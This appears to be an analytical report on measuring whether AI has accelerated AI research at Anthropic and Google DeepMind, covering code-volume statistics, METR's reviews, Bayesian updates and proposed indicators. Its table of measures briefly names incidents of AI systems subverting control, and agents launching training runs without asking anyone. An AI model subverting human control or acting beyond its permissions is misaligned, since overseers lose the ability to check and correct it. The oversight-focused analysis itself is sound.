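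Most published evidence about AI's part in research measures *activity*, such as lines of code, experiments or hours of AI use, rather than *output*, which here means better models. Anthropic wrote in a June article that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) describes a securities filing according to which daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter.

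Output is a better sign than activity that AI has crossed a threshold and is not only being tried out, because AI makes activity cheap. Once a program can write a thousand lines of code for a few cents, a company will have it write many lines that it would never have paid a person to write. The amount of code therefore grows quickly whether or not research does.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI has greatly sped up research at a laboratory (all figures here are invented). The amount of code written at least doubles in 95 per cent of laboratories where this has happened and 80 per cent of those where it hasn't. Models start to improve twice as fast, without faster growth in computing power, in 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

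| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much code | 1.2 | 34% |
| Models improving twice as fast | 6 | 72% |
| No faster improvement | 0.44 | 16% |

Evidence from ordinary software companies supports the distinction. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). If both percentages apply to the same developers, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of more than 700 software firms, but this may be the same study, so it should not count as separate evidence.

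### How much code can research use?

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, discusses a model that helps explain the gap between code and results. In the model, every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting its results. If coding used to take half of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team can spend all its time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which requires only twice as much code.

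More generally, if the other work took a share *n* of the team's time, then

*largest useful increase in code = 1 / n*

A team could use 8 times as much code in this way only if its other work had taken at most an eighth of its time. For 45 times as much code, the limit is a forty-fifth, or about 2 per cent. Few research teams can have worked like that, so much of the extra code must be something the old projects would not have needed, such as additional experiments, convenient tools or waste. Additional experiments may still be useful, so the model doesn't show that the extra code is worthless. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

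Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress would speed up if employees worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses the claim that one of Anthropic's models had quadrupled the productivity of the company's employees. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times the old productivity. The article is very sceptical of that estimate and offers a guess of about 5 times. A model by the AI Futures Project puts the figure at around 8. If the article's guess is right, a true quadrupling would come close to doubling progress, but by Anthropic's estimate it would fall far short. Analysts who agree entirely about the observed activity can therefore disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold.

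Employees' own estimates don't solve the problem either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Two laboratories in the autumn of 2026

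AI was writing most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind by October 2026, but that fact did not indicate which of them had sped up. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. METR, however, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

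METR based much of its estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

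METR had to rule out other causes to show that AI caused the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate of progress has doubled, this would mean that AI raised it from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times. METR stressed that it was very unsure and would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3.

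METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". That limit matters when interpreting Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts the verb in quotation marks with some reason, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, people supervised the work, and a quarter of the work need not produce a quarter of the progress. The rise from under 1 per cent in six months is still hard to dismiss as a trial, because companies don't usually hand over that much of their main business as an experiment. It is good evidence that Anthropic increasingly relies on Claude, but weaker evidence that Claude could do the research alone.

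The evidence from Google DeepMind changed within weeks. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Anthropic's definition requires.

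AI may have begun to speed up the laboratory's work between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a broader standard or speaking to an audience that likes to hear about rapid progress. The chief of an AI company would probably praise its AI in an interview in any of these cases, so the remark is weak evidence. The laboratory's more frequent releases are not much better evidence, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. A clear rise in the internal index that had been steady in October would be much more convincing.

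### Proposed measures

Several groups have proposed ways to track the automation of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of AI capabilities may not reflect how much companies automate in practice, or whether people can keep up with overseeing it. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The table adds two measures inferred from the military cases, and its last column is also inference.

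| Measure | Where it comes from | What could change it without a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people | Chan and colleagues | A rise in the price of chips |
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | A reorganisation |
| Incidents of AI systems subverting control | Chan and colleagues | Better detection |
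| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | A more generous rater |
| How well people oversee AI agents | Anthropic | New monitoring software |
| How the company allocates its computing power | Anthropic | Relabelled projects |
| Automation rating for each research task | Epoch AI | Raters' optimism |
| Whether staff understand the AI's work | *Comprehension Audits* | High staff turnover |
| Loss of speed while a new model is off limits | Inference | Holidays, or heavy use of older models |
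| Inability to go back to the old way of working | Inference | A general shortage of engineers |

How researchers spend their time is one of the better measures. If they stop writing code and spend their days choosing between the AI's proposals, their work has changed in a way that a short trial would hardly require. Subversion incidents instead show whether people still control the work they have delegated.

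*Comprehension Audits* calls several of Chan and colleagues' measures, such as staff views and improvements in computing efficiency, lagging proxies for automation. They would change only after AI had taken over part of the research. The forward movement of Iraq's artillery in 1990 was a similarly late sign, giving at most a day's warning. An early indicator would have to track something companies do beforehand, such as giving AI agents permission to start large training runs without asking anyone. That suggestion is also an inference.

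The tests that measure output are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own tests are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. A test on which last year's model scored 97 per cent can't show that this year's is twice as good. Saturation makes progress harder to detect, as concealment does with an army's preparations, although nobody is hiding anything here.

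### What outsiders can see

AI companies hold the most informative evidence about AI research and control its release. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its rivals do the same. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies.

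Judging whether AI has crossed a threshold can depend heavily on seeing the private version of a risk report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

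Both versions may have been honest, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A developer can reduce such doubts by letting outsiders watch continuously instead of having them review a report afterwards. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun. The evaluators could check the allocation of computing power during the six-week delay and compare the speed of research before and after each 14-day wait. Everyone else would learn the results only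 if the evaluators could publish them.
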